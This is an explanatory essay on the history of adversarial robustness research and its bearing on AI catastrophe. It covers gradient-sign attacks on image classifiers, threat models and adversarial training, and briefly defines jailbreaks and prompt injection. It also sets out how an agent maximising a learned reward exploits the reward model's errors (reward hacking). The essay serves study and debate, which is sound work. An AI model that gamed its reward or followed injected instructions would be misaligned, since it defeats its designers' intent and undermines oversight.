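# Adversarial robustness research as work against AI catastrophe: how judgments of it changed and which held up

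## What adversarial examples are and what has been claimed about them

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps behaving correctly when someone or something searches for inputs that make it fail. Researchers have worked on the subject since the early 2010s, at first mainly with image classifiers and lately mainly with language models. Some have seen it as a way to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, meaning mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Others have seen it as ordinary computer security. Much of the disagreement depends on what "adversarial robustness" covers, which has changed over time.

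In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change that would make an image-classifying neural network mislabel a picture it had classified correctly. They treated this as an optimisation problem. Given a picture x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r for which the network gives x + r that label, keeping every pixel within its legal range. Solving the problem exactly is hard, but an approximate search found a change that a person could hardly see for every picture on every network they tried. In one set of photographs, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture "ostrich". Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, credits Battista Biggio and his co-authors with similar attacks published earlier in 2013, and Mądry, in *Machine Learning*, a lecture on robustness,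 lists related work from 2004 onward.

Random noise causes far fewer errors than changes chosen to fool a network. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise that people could barely read the digits, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%. The changes also worked across models. Digits altered to fool one network caused a second, smaller network to err 20.3% of the time, while random noise 1.5 times as large caused it no errors. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack on their own model and try it on someone else's.

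### Why tiny changes work

The best-known adversarial example is a picture of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added an imperceptible pattern to it and ran both versions through GoogLeNet, another image classifier. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3%, in the figure that Gleave (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reproduces. The recipe fits on one line:

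x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

x is the original picture as a list of numbers, x′ is the altered picture, y is the correct label and θ is the model's parameters. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives how fast the loss would rise for a small increase in each number in the picture. The formula keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every number in the picture changes by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

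To explain why so little is enough, Goodfellow and colleagues needed only a linear model, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, and take ε = 0.007 again. If every change has the same sign as its weight, every change pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

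0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5.

Give the same changes random signs and they mostly cancel. The expected shift is zero, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.03.

Each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases, but the aligned shift is nearly 400 times the random one. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, a shift of 10.5 can raise the probability of the wrong class from under 1% to over 99%. The aligned shift grows with image size, because the limit on each pixel stays the same while more pixels add to the sum.

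The experimental results were consistent with the arithmetic. A network trained in the ordinary way misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits. Training on digits with random noise of the same size made little difference (the error rate was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise), while training on adversarial digits cut the error rate to 17.9%.

Whether linearity is the main cause is less certain. Mądry's lecture describes an experiment that suggests a different one. His group altered photographs of dogs until a network took them for cats, relabelled them "cat", did the reverse with photographs of cats, and trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled pictures. The new network then classified ordinary dog and cat photographs correctly 78% of the time. So the alterations contained real information about dogs and cats, in patterns that people do not notice and that a tiny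 change can reverse. This would also explain why adversarial examples carry over between models, since networks that learn from similar data would pick up the same patterns. Theorists are still working on the question, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent contribution.

### What the attacker may do

A claim that a model is robust means little without a description of the attacker. Security researchers call this description a threat model, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses nearly the same headings in its taxonomy of attacks. Attackers' goals vary. Someone trying to get malicious software past a filter only needs the filter to classify it as safe, while someone trying to enter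 a building by fooling face recognition has to pass for a particular person with access. Knowledge ranges from full access to the model's parameters, the "white box" case, to various "black box" cases in which the attacker can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which is an old rule of cryptography.

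The attacker's capabilities have caused the most confusion. Most early research used the small-perturbation setting, also called norm-bounded, in which the attacker starts from a real picture x and may submit any picture x′ within distance ε of x. Under the most common measure of distance, the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. Goodfellow's 2018 lecture presents this limit as a practical way to know the right answer for each test picture, though it is easy to mistake for a theory of how attackers behave. Human labelling is slow and expensive, but a picture close enough to a labelled panda is still a panda. He called the setting a toy game and warned that real attacks would not stay within it. Carlini and colleagues conceded that it is "highly limited", but thought that a model that fails even there will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

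The toy game did give the field a precise statement of what a defender wants. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed perturbations, L is the loss, and E is the average over the data. In the inner part, the attacker finds the allowed change δ to each picture that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the defender chooses parameters θ that keep the loss low despite those changes. Adversarial training puts this into practice by searching for damaging changes to a batch of training pictures, updating the model on the altered pictures with their correct labels, and repeating, so that each round of attack is aimed at the current model.

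If the loss is small under the worst allowed change, no allowed attack can succeed. But the trainer can only approximate the inner search, and the guarantee covers only changes within S. The 2017 models kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried. Mądry and colleagues concluded that secure networks were within reach. Goodfellow's lecture reports that within a year others had broken the MNIST model by measuring the size of the change differently. In their 2026 position paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues judge that the small-perturbation problem remains "largely unsolved".

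Whether the attacker or the defender moves first matters as much as the size of the change. If the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attack and usually wins. In practice, the defender publishes or deploys something and the attacker then studies it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the example of a classifier that stops reporting probabilities and gives only its top label. Attacks that follow the gradient now fail, because a tiny change to the input no longer changes the output. But the classifier still gets wrong every picture it got wrong before, and the attacker can find those pictures by attacking a substitute model. This defence would have passed a test that used only off-the-shelf attacks. Carlini and colleagues regard such tests as nearly worthless,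 and report that better attacks soon broke most published defences.

### Attacks, accidents and rare failures

Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, which will not recognise a fish. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it encounters in use. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* uses "robustness" in a broad sense that includes this kind of failure, covering work on any system that seems fine in general but fails in certain circumstances, including under deliberate attack.

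Goodfellow points out in his lecture that an attacker breaks two assumptions behind an ordinary accuracy figure. The attacker can choose inputs that differ from ordinary ones in exactly the ways that cause errors, and he can send the same input repeatedly. A model that misclassifies one picture in ten thousand has an average accuracy of 99.99% and will rarely fail on naturally occurring pictures. But if an attacker finds one of the pictures it misclassifies and sends it every time, the model will be wrong every time.

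Worst-case performance is a system's behaviour on the most damaging input that can occur, and it has to be measured differently from average performance. A few hundred random samples give a fair estimate of the average but almost no information about rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching such a failure, yet if the system handled a billion requests a day, it would fail about daily. Where a single failure would be catastrophic, people want high-stakes reliability, which means a failure rate low enough for that setting. Sampling cannot establish this, but a determined adversary can sometimes find the failure, or search without finding it and so give some evidence that it is not there. This is why people with no particular interest in hackers have cared about adversarial examples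 as a way to test systems.

### From altered pixels to any input that works

Szegedy and colleagues used "adversarial examples" to mean inputs altered by small, imperceptible changes. By 2017 Goodfellow, who coined the term, and his co-authors at OpenAI had dropped that condition and counted any input that an attacker intentionally designs to cause a mistake. Goodfellow's example was a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which he took to confuse a classifier and which the classifier tagged only as "material". His definition judges mistakes against correct behaviour rather than human perception, because people have optical illusions of their own. It also includes attempts that fail, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

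If adversarial examples don't have to involve a small change, the term covers many more cases. Gleave's slides include a photograph of a revolver that a classifier labels "mousetrap" after a rotation. They also include a simulated game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker, and the adversarial input is the blocker's behaviour. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, and one trained specifically against that runner won 86%.

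Language models widened the category again. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help it was trained to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on most or all requests in a forbidden domain. A prompt injection is text placed in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows it instead of its user. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats jailbreaks as the language-model form of adversarial examples. The boundaries are still disputed. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objected when an earlier NIST report classified jailbreaks as a type of prompt injection. Companies respond to jailbreaks with misuse safeguards, which are measures meant to stop users from getting dangerous help from a model, such as refusal training, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, monitoring and account bans.

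The wider definition is closer to real danger but harder to work with. The right answer for a picture depends on what it shows, so replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack, and it made sense to limit how much an attacker could change. There are some kinds of help a language model should never give, whatever the prompt, so nothing naturally limits what the attacker may type. Somebody also has to decide which outputs count as harmful, and Rando and colleagues find no formal definition to rely on. They note an opposing view, that preventing an output for every prompt might be simpler than getting every picture right, but reply that a user can often split a harmful request into parts that look harmless.

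A training process can also do the searching, without a person looking for mistakes to exploit. Developers often train one AI system against the scores of another, a supervising model that rates, checks or filters its behaviour. Training then rewards whatever gets a high score, including outputs that the supervising model scores highly by mistake. Nobody intends the mistake, so these outputs do not fit Goodfellow's definition neatly, but here too a search finds inputs on which a model fails.

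### Three judgments that people run together

People who say that adversarial robustness matters for AI safety may mean any of three things. They may mean that the problem matters, because models that break under attack make a catastrophe more likely. They may mean that the papers people actually write about it make a catastrophe less likely. Or they may mean that more people should work on it. The first claim can be true without the second, because papers about a serious problem can be useless, and the second can be true without the third, because a field that produces useful papers may already have enough people.

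People who compare causes for funding or careers use the terms importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good it would do to solve a problem, which here means how much a solution would lower the risk of catastrophe. Tractability is how much progress extra effort would produce. Neglectedness is how little work a problem gets relative to its importance. It affects the value of additional work because the first people to work on a problem usually make the easiest gains. Importance alone determines whether the problem matters, while the existing research's usefulness depends partly on tractability and partly on whether researchers have picked a version of the problem that resembles the dangerous one. Career advice needs to consider all three, plus what else the person would be doing.

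Gleave's slides show how much the answers can differ. They list solving adversarial robustness as one option for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their designers intend, and mark it "Impactful, but probably intractable", given a decade of limited progress on small perturbations. He was more excited about alignment methods that keep working when their parts have faults. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that the safety community had often assumed the problem would go away naturally. This is a different reason for leaving the subject alone, since it implies that extra safety researchers are not needed, whether or not the problem is important. A critic who shows that small-perturbation defences never stop a real attacker has undermined the existing research without showing that the problem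 matters any less. A supporter who shows that a jailbreak could help a terrorist has established that the problem is important, but still has to show that some known line of research would prevent it.

The prevailing view of adversarial robustness research has gone through three phases. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five practical research problems about AI accidents, and in February 2017 OpenAI called adversarial examples a concrete safety problem too. From roughly 2018 to 2022, many alignment researchers set the work aside as security research, although *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) still named robustness as one of four problems ready for research. Since 2023, jailbreaks, and then the safeguards that companies built against misuse, have renewed interest in it.

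## The case for treating adversarial examples as a safety problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift. Adversarial examples are not among them. Amodei and colleagues were writing about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and a deliberate attack does not fit that definition. They put what a malicious adversary can do to a machine-learning system under "Security", in a short list of related topics that also included privacy and fairness, though they called research on those topics urgent and promising too.

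Distributional shift, the problem that sounds closest to adversarial examples, concerns unfamiliar inputs that nobody chose in order to cause harm. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a speech system that was trained on clean recordings and transcribes noisy ones badly but with high confidence. They wanted a model to do reasonably well on such inputs and to detect when it is doing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. A model could do all of that and still fail against someone searching for the input it handles worst.

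In 2016, Amodei and colleagues discussed adversarial examples as part of reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designer did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess could close its eyes. Some rewards depend on concepts too abstract to program by hand, so a neural network has to learn them, and such a network can have "adversarial counterexamples". Amodei and colleagues suggested adversarial training as a remedy but warned that it would address only a subset of reward hacking. So prominent researchers at the time thought that adversarial examples mattered for safety, but mainly in the model that computes an AI system's reward. Their paper gives little support to the stronger claim that they favoured research on attacks against image classifiers.

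### A hard problem that researchers could already study

OpenAI came much closer to that stronger claim in a February 2017 post. It called adversarial examples "a good aspect of security to work on" because they were a concrete AI safety problem that researchers could address in the short term, and because fixing them was hard enough to need serious research. OpenAI apparently considered the subject both security and safety.

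The post mainly argued that adversarial examples were a safety problem researchers could already study. Discussions of AI safety usually concern agents far more intelligent than humans, and in 2017 nobody could run an experiment on one. But even simple algorithms already behaved in ways their designers did not intend. OpenAI described a picture of a washing machine that a classifier mislabelled as a safe, even after someone had printed it on ordinary paper and photographed it with a phone. It also cited work on agents that learn video games by trial and error. Changes to the screen too subtle for a person to notice could make such an agent move its Pong paddle down instead of up.

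OpenAI's evidence that the problem was hard came from failed defences. Only two methods, adversarial training and defensive distillation, had given significant protection, and attackers with more computing power could break both. Defensive distillation trains a model on the probabilities that an earlier model assigns to each label, which smooths the new model's responses. OpenAI also found that both methods worked partly by accidentally hiding the gradient, which left them open to attacks prepared on a substitute model. OpenAI gave two explanations for the difficulty. Researchers had no good theory of the solutions to the attacker's search problem, so they could not prove that a defence ruled them out. A secure model also has to give good outputs for every possible input, whereas ordinary models do well on the tiny fraction of inputs they receive.

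This argument for practice works only if what people learn from fooling and defending today's classifiers helps with the more capable systems that might cause a catastrophe. Difficulty alone doesn't show that it will, since factoring large numbers is also hard, concrete and available for study, and nobody recommends it as practice for AI safety. OpenAI pointed to a real similarity, the gap between what designers intend and what algorithms do, but this similarity is so broad that it would also justify studying many other kinds of software failure. The more specific lessons that might transfer are a defence that works on any neural network, or only a way to test defences properly, which would be useful even if every defence so far had failed.

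### Maximising a learned reward

Later in 2017, Goodfellow drew a more specific link between adversarial examples and advanced AI in *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI* (Goodfellow, 2017), a talk at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NIPS. He argued that anyone who wants alignment to guarantee safety probably has to solve adversarial robustness first. He described alignment as learning and respecting human preferences. By that description, an image classifier is already a modest attempt at alignment, since it learns people's preferences about how to categorise pictures.

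The argument concerns agents that learn by maximising a reward. For many tasks nobody can write the reward down, so developers supervise the agent with a reward model, which has learned to predict what people would prefer. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), a report on the conference, describes one method in which a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal, and a model learns from many such choices. Researchers used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to demonstrate.

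An attacker who wants a classifier to see an aeroplane looks for the input x with the highest value of

p("airplane" | x).

An agent that maximises a learned reward looks for the behaviour x with the highest value of

r̂(x) = r(x) + e(x),

where r(x) is how much people would really value the behaviour, e(x) is the reward model's error and r̂(x) is the score the agent receives. In both cases a search looks for whatever a neural network scores most highly, and the agent's search cannot tell r from e. Goodfellow concluded that maximising a reward puts a system's components "under exactly the same situation as adversarial attack".

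A reward model with good average accuracy can be adequate for a weak agent but dangerous for a strong one. Suppose a reward model scores a million possible behaviours and is exactly right about all but one. The best of the others is worth 10. The exception is worth −50, but the model scores it 11. The model's average error is about 0.00006, which would be an excellent result on any ordinary test, yet an agent that searches all million behaviours for the highest score will choose the exception. An agent that tries a thousand at random and keeps the highest-scoring one has only a 0.1% chance of coming across it.

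Goodfellow considered two ways around the problem. The first is for a system to imitate things people have liked before, instead of searching for the behaviour they would like most. This is easier, but he thought the image generators of 2017 showed that it was still unreliable. One of them had learned that cats are furry animals with floating symbols around them, presumably because so many cat pictures on the internet have captions. The second is for the agent to act cautiously when it is unsure what people want. *Deep Safety* describes one such proposal from the same conference. When the agent first encounters lava, it considers it equally likely that its designer wants it to avoid, ignore or seek lava, so it keeps away. But this works only if the agent is unsure when it is about to make a mistake. Classifiers are often more confident about adversarial examples than about ordinary pictures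 they get right, as with the panda classified as a gibbon, so Goodfellow doubted that uncertainty would warn the agent of its mistakes. The Future of Life Institute report draws the same conclusion from his talk.

Goodfellow hedged this claim. He did not think alignment was necessarily the best route to safety, or even a necessary one, since people with different values manage to coexist, and some people's values are bad. He said that limiting an AI system's impact, or keeping its actions reversible, might be easier to build in than a full model of human preferences. He also said that adversarial examples within a small distance of a real picture "are not the real problem". For alignment, he wanted researchers to study the inputs that a reward-maximiser would reach, but the two defences he presented were for image classifiers. The optimiser argument gave robustness a central role in alignment,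 but it did not show that existing papers studied the right inputs.

The argument works only if powerful AI systems get their goals, or a large part of their training, from a learned model of what people want. They must also search hard enough to find that model's mistakes, and some of those mistakes must be dangerous rather than merely useless. Developers must also fail to catch the problem by other means, such as collecting new human judgments as the agent's behaviour changes. The comparison with an attacker is also looser than "exactly the same situation" suggests. Someone altering a picture can set every pixel directly, while an agent has to act in an environment, which limits the inputs it can present to its reward model. Whether agents find such mistakes in practice is an empirical question, and Goodfellow's 2017 evidence came mainly from people attacking models.

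*Concrete Problems* contained a shorter version of the argument. Amodei and colleagues wrote that a machine-learning system has an adversarial relationship with its reward function, and that the contest is lopsided because the system can be powerful while the reward function is fixed and cannot respond. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, which would look for situations that the first system rates highly and people rate poorly. They also suggested combining several rewards, so that fooling one would not be enough, but noted that some bad behaviours might fool them all.

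### Failures that ordinary testing misses

The third argument is that high-stakes systems must be reliable, so developers need a way to find rare failures before they deploy a system. This holds even without an attacker or an agent that exploits its reward. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made this case in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019), comparing the problem with debugging ordinary software. Besides checking how often a program works on typical inputs, programmers look for inputs that break it, and sometimes prove that none exist.

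The first of DeepMind's three approaches was adversarial testing, in which an automated adversary searches for situations where an agent will fail. One version searched directly for conditions that gave the agent the lowest expected reward. Another trained a model on the agent's experience to predict which situations were likely to cause failure, and concentrated the tests there. Kohli and colleagues reported that these methods found in minutes failures that random testing would have taken days to uncover, or might have missed altogether. In one experiment, agents navigated to a goal in a three-dimensional maze. They matched human performance on average and almost never had much trouble with randomly sampled mazes, but the adversary found mazes on which they nearly always failed. The failures persisted even after the researchers removed many of the walls, which made the mazes look surprisingly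 easy.

The mazes support this argument better than the panda does. An agent might meet a maze with a few walls without any attacker being involved, and the search revealed a weakness that average performance had hidden. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, devoted a research programme of his own to rare catastrophic failures of this kind.

However, a failed search for attacks is weak evidence that none exist, as the many broken defences of image classifiers had shown. DeepMind's other two approaches, robust training and formal verification, therefore tried to calculate limits on what any adversary could achieve. One simple technique, interval bound propagation, passes a range of inputs through the network instead of a single input. Suppose one unit of the network computes 2a − b, where a is 0.5, b is 0.2, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The lowest possible output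 is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives a range for each final score. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted change can cause a misclassification. Developers can also train the network to keep these ranges narrow. DeepMind reported that this lowered the provable error rate, meaning the highest error rate that any adversary could cause, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

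The calculated ranges are often wider than necessary. If the network contains two identical copies of the unit above and a later unit subtracts one copy's output from the other's, the result is always 0. But the technique treats the copies as if they could vary separately, and returns a range from −0.6 to 0.6. It can therefore fail to prove that a safe network is safe, though it never certifies an unsafe one. DeepMind's verification work used more elaborate mathematics to tighten such ranges. Successful attacks give a lower bound on the worst-case error rate, and proofs give an upper bound.

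Any such proof covers only the property that developers have written down, and "the agent never does anything catastrophic" is much harder to write down than "no pixel changes by more than ε". Kohli and colleagues acknowledged that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, and described small perturbations as a "testbed" for methods that researchers should extend to properties that matter in the real world. The argument from reliability therefore supports robustness research if researchers can make that extension, and if the test adversary can produce the kinds of situation that would make a real system fail catastrophically. The argument also assumes that one mistake by a model is enough to cause a catastrophe. A modest failure rate might be tolerable where other safeguards would catch the mistake.

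### Grants for robustness research

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on global catastrophic risks, was paying for robustness research before Goodfellow gave his talk. In May 2017 it recommended $1,337,600 over four years for Percy Liang and three graduate students at Stanford. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) lists robustness against adversarial attacks as one of four topics Liang planned to choose from. The others were formal verification, models that indicate when their outputs may be wrong, and ways to specify goals in something like ordinary language. Liang's reasoning resembled OpenAI's. He expected progress that experiments could confirm, and thought the resulting principles were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, though that effect would be much harder to evaluate. Open Philanthropy disagreed with him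 about which problems were most important but left his agenda open.

Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning most fully for one of the smallest awards, a $100,000 gift for machine-learning security research at Stanford by Dan Boneh and his student Florian Tramèr. It wrote that such research probes the worst-case performance of learned models, and that this was a promising way to ensure models are "doing the right thing" in a way that generalises. It expected excellent security research to be "very important for AI safety", thought highly of Tramèr, and hoped that more money would nudge the field in a useful direction. It also gave $150,000 to the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning for a taxonomy of known attacks and related work, hoping to advance machine-learning security as a field.

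By the end of 2021 the funder had also made three-year grants specifically for robustness. The ten in this table total about $4.96 million.

| Researcher | Institution | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | University of Washington | $730,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Wieland Brendel | University of Tübingen | $590,000 | Open Philanthropy |
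| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | Longterm Wiki |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | University of Southern California | $320,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| Matthias Hein | University of Tübingen | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
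| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |

Santurkar's and Jia's grants date from August 2021, according to the entries *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)* and *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* in Longterm Wiki's grant database. Aditi Raghunathan at Carnegie Mellon also received support that month, and Open Philanthropy later gave $343,235 for her research on adversarial examples.

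The funder said little about its reasons for these grants beyond calling the research "a means to improve AI safety". Mądry's lecture slides at MIT CSAIL give only slightly more detail, listing security, safety and alignment as reasons why brittle models are a problem. The grants show that people worried about catastrophe thought robustness research was worth several million dollars, but they are weaker evidence of the research's actual value. With the Liang grant, Open Philanthropy also wanted to train younger researchers and establish AI safety as an academic field. Those benefits could justify funding a good professor and three students even if their defences against adversarial examples had no practical use.

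### The defence in 2021 and 2022

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) was a major safety agenda that gave adversarial robustness its own section. It divided robustness into withstanding rare, extreme events and withstanding adversaries. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written *Concrete Problems*, which had treated attacks by people as a neighbouring topic rather than part of its agenda. The main examples in the 2021 paper were neural networks that detect intruders or malicious software, which fail if an adversary can evade them by changing its behaviour. Defences were struggling to keep pace with attacks, and the paper called for much more research.

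Hendrycks and colleagues also argued for starting early. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense which found that people make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. They added that solutions need time as well as expert review, citing Alfred Kempe's published proof of the four colour theorem, which stood for years before anyone found the flaw. Researchers also found flaws in published defences against adversarial examples, but more quickly. Early work is most valuable, though, if the systems that eventually matter resemble the ones researchers can study now, a premise that OpenAI's argument also relied on.

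Hendrycks and colleagues defended adversarial robustness research but criticized much of it. Most of it limited the attacker to small perturbations, and they advised against focusing too heavily on any one simplification. A malware author has no reason to make a program look almost identical to a harmless one, and someone trying to get a film past a copyright filter can rotate the picture. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted researchers to study attacks that people can see and attacks that defenders do not know about in advance. They also wanted defences to use advantages that real systems have, such as several cameras that an attacker would have to fool consistently, or the ability to adapt while in use.

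*Unsolved Problems* says little about human extinction. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside explained in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that this was deliberate, because much of the paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risks, which could destroy humanity or permanently curtail its potential. In the post, they went over many of the same problems with those risks in view. They described adversarial examples as evidence that optimisers can easily exploit weaknesses in AI systems and cause egregious mistakes. They had the same worry about models that judge whether an action is ethical, and said that the values these models assign should not be vulnerable to optimisers. They thought robustness might be easier to achieve in one limited area than across many tasks, and that if developers could have it in only one area, it should be moral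 decision-making.

They did not expect more data and computing power to solve the problem. No model had human-level robustness even on MNIST, and Tesla had not made its cars reliable with petabytes of driving data. They also conceded that future attackers would have more options than researchers usually studied. Their case therefore depends on today's research being useful against attacks it does not yet cover.

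Hendrycks and Woodside rated each problem from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. They rated adversarial robustness high in importance, medium in tractability and low in neglectedness, because many machine-learning researchers already worked on it. Research on making AI systems averse to gaining power got the same ratings for importance and tractability but the top rating for neglectedness, since only a handful of people were doing it. Research on honest AI, which aims to build models that assert only what they believe, also matched robustness on importance and tractability and was far more neglected. By these ratings, a new safety researcher with no particular talent for robustness would have done better to work on power aversion or honesty.

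## The case that it was security research with little bearing on catastrophe

Hendrycks and Woodside thought adversarial robustness was important but already had plenty of researchers. Others had been making harsher criticisms since 2018. Some said the published papers studied the wrong attacks. Some expected companies or better models to solve the problem without help from safety researchers. Some thought a catastrophe was more likely to come from a system with bad aims than from one that could be fooled.

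### Attackers who don't need to be subtle

The most detailed criticism came from inside the field. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reviewed papers that proposed defences against small perturbations. Well over fifty of these papers used much the same rules: the attacker receives a picture drawn at random from ordinary data and may change it by no more than ε. Many presented this as security work, and one called small perturbations a "major security concern in real-world applications". Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers had to obey those rules.

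Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what inputs they can submit. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but viewers will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. Someone who plays a hidden command to a stranger's voice assistant needs a sound that nobody in the room finds suspicious. Spammers can write any message that still delivers the advertisement, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can hold anything up to the camera. The most restricted attackers must start from a given input and make a change that no person could detect. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where attackers faced that restriction and could not find a convincing one. A subtle change might help an attacker, but he can make an obvious change if the subtle one fails.

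The usual example in the literature was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. But an attacker who wants a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down without knowing any machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues had similar doubts about licence plates altered to fool traffic cameras, since a driver who wrongly gets a ticket can contest it, and a person will then look at the photograph.

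Some defences made a simpler attack easier. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. If a defence raises the error rate on such pictures from 5% to 10%, the attacker needs about 10 attempts on average instead of 20. Many of the defences did raise that error rate. Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry's MNIST model, which had withstood many attacks that followed the rules it was designed for. When they changed only the background of each picture and left the digit easy to read, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. An attacker who knew nothing about the model could also draw a random line across the picture and find an error within six tries about half the time.

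Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about part of this. He thought the sheer number of inputs on which a model errs usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. He wanted developers to weigh ordinary errors against errors under attack according to how often they expected attacks. Suppose a defence raises the ordinary error rate from 5% to 10% but cuts the error rate under attack from 100% to 50%. If attackers send a fraction p of the inputs, the defence lowers the total number of errors when

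50p > 5(1 − p),

that is, when p is above about 9%. For one real defence, the threshold was 7.1%. The calculation assumes that attackers use the kind of attack the defence was built for, though, which is what his co-authors doubted.

*Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey that appeared three months later, made the economic point more bluntly. It argued that most of the security claims "remain invalid" because almost no papers had compared these attacks with other ways of achieving the same end. Raff, Benaroch and Farris have since argued that most real applications may not immediately need adversarially robust models, since other design choices might deal with the risk without reducing accuracy.

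The best reply at the time was that real attackers are only one reason to study the subject. In February 2019 Carlini and colleagues listed three reasons: to defend against people who will attack a system, to estimate worst-case performance (for example, of a self-driving car's vision system), and to measure progress towards human-level abilities. The last two hold even if a saboteur would rather knock down a road sign than alter it to fool the car.

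Catherine Olsson drew a similar distinction a month later in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019). She thought adversarial examples were well worth studying but found most explanations of the danger they posed "overly literal". She saw them as a proof of concept, showing that no system is safe if its safety depends on a classifier never making an obvious mistake, because people can find such examples so easily. A commenter on her post wasn't sure that researchers saw their work this way, since many papers announced new types of adversarial example without giving such a reason. The commenter suggested that some researchers might describe real-world threats because they thought reviewers required it.

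Gilmer and colleagues seriously weakened the claim that small-perturbation defences protect real products. But they objected that the work was poor security research, not that it was only security research. They exempted studies with other motives, as well as older work on spam and malicious software. They also suggested presenting small-perturbation defences as contributions to machine learning in general, since errors found by an adversary are still worth removing. Their criticism therefore has little effect on the argument from high-stakes reliability, though it gives safety researchers little reason to read the fifty papers.

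### Safety claims that went further than the results

Shah (2018) highlighted Gilmer's paper in *Alignment Newsletter #28*, his digest of alignment research. Dan H, who summarised it for the newsletter, called it "my favorite paper of the year" because it countered media coverage and "research lab PR" that predicted doom from adversarial examples. A blogger, in a post also titled *Motivating the rules of the game for adversarial example research*, called the paper one of the most "level-headed" things they had read on AI safety or security in a while. So by October 2018, some people in the alignment community thought that others had oversold the subject.

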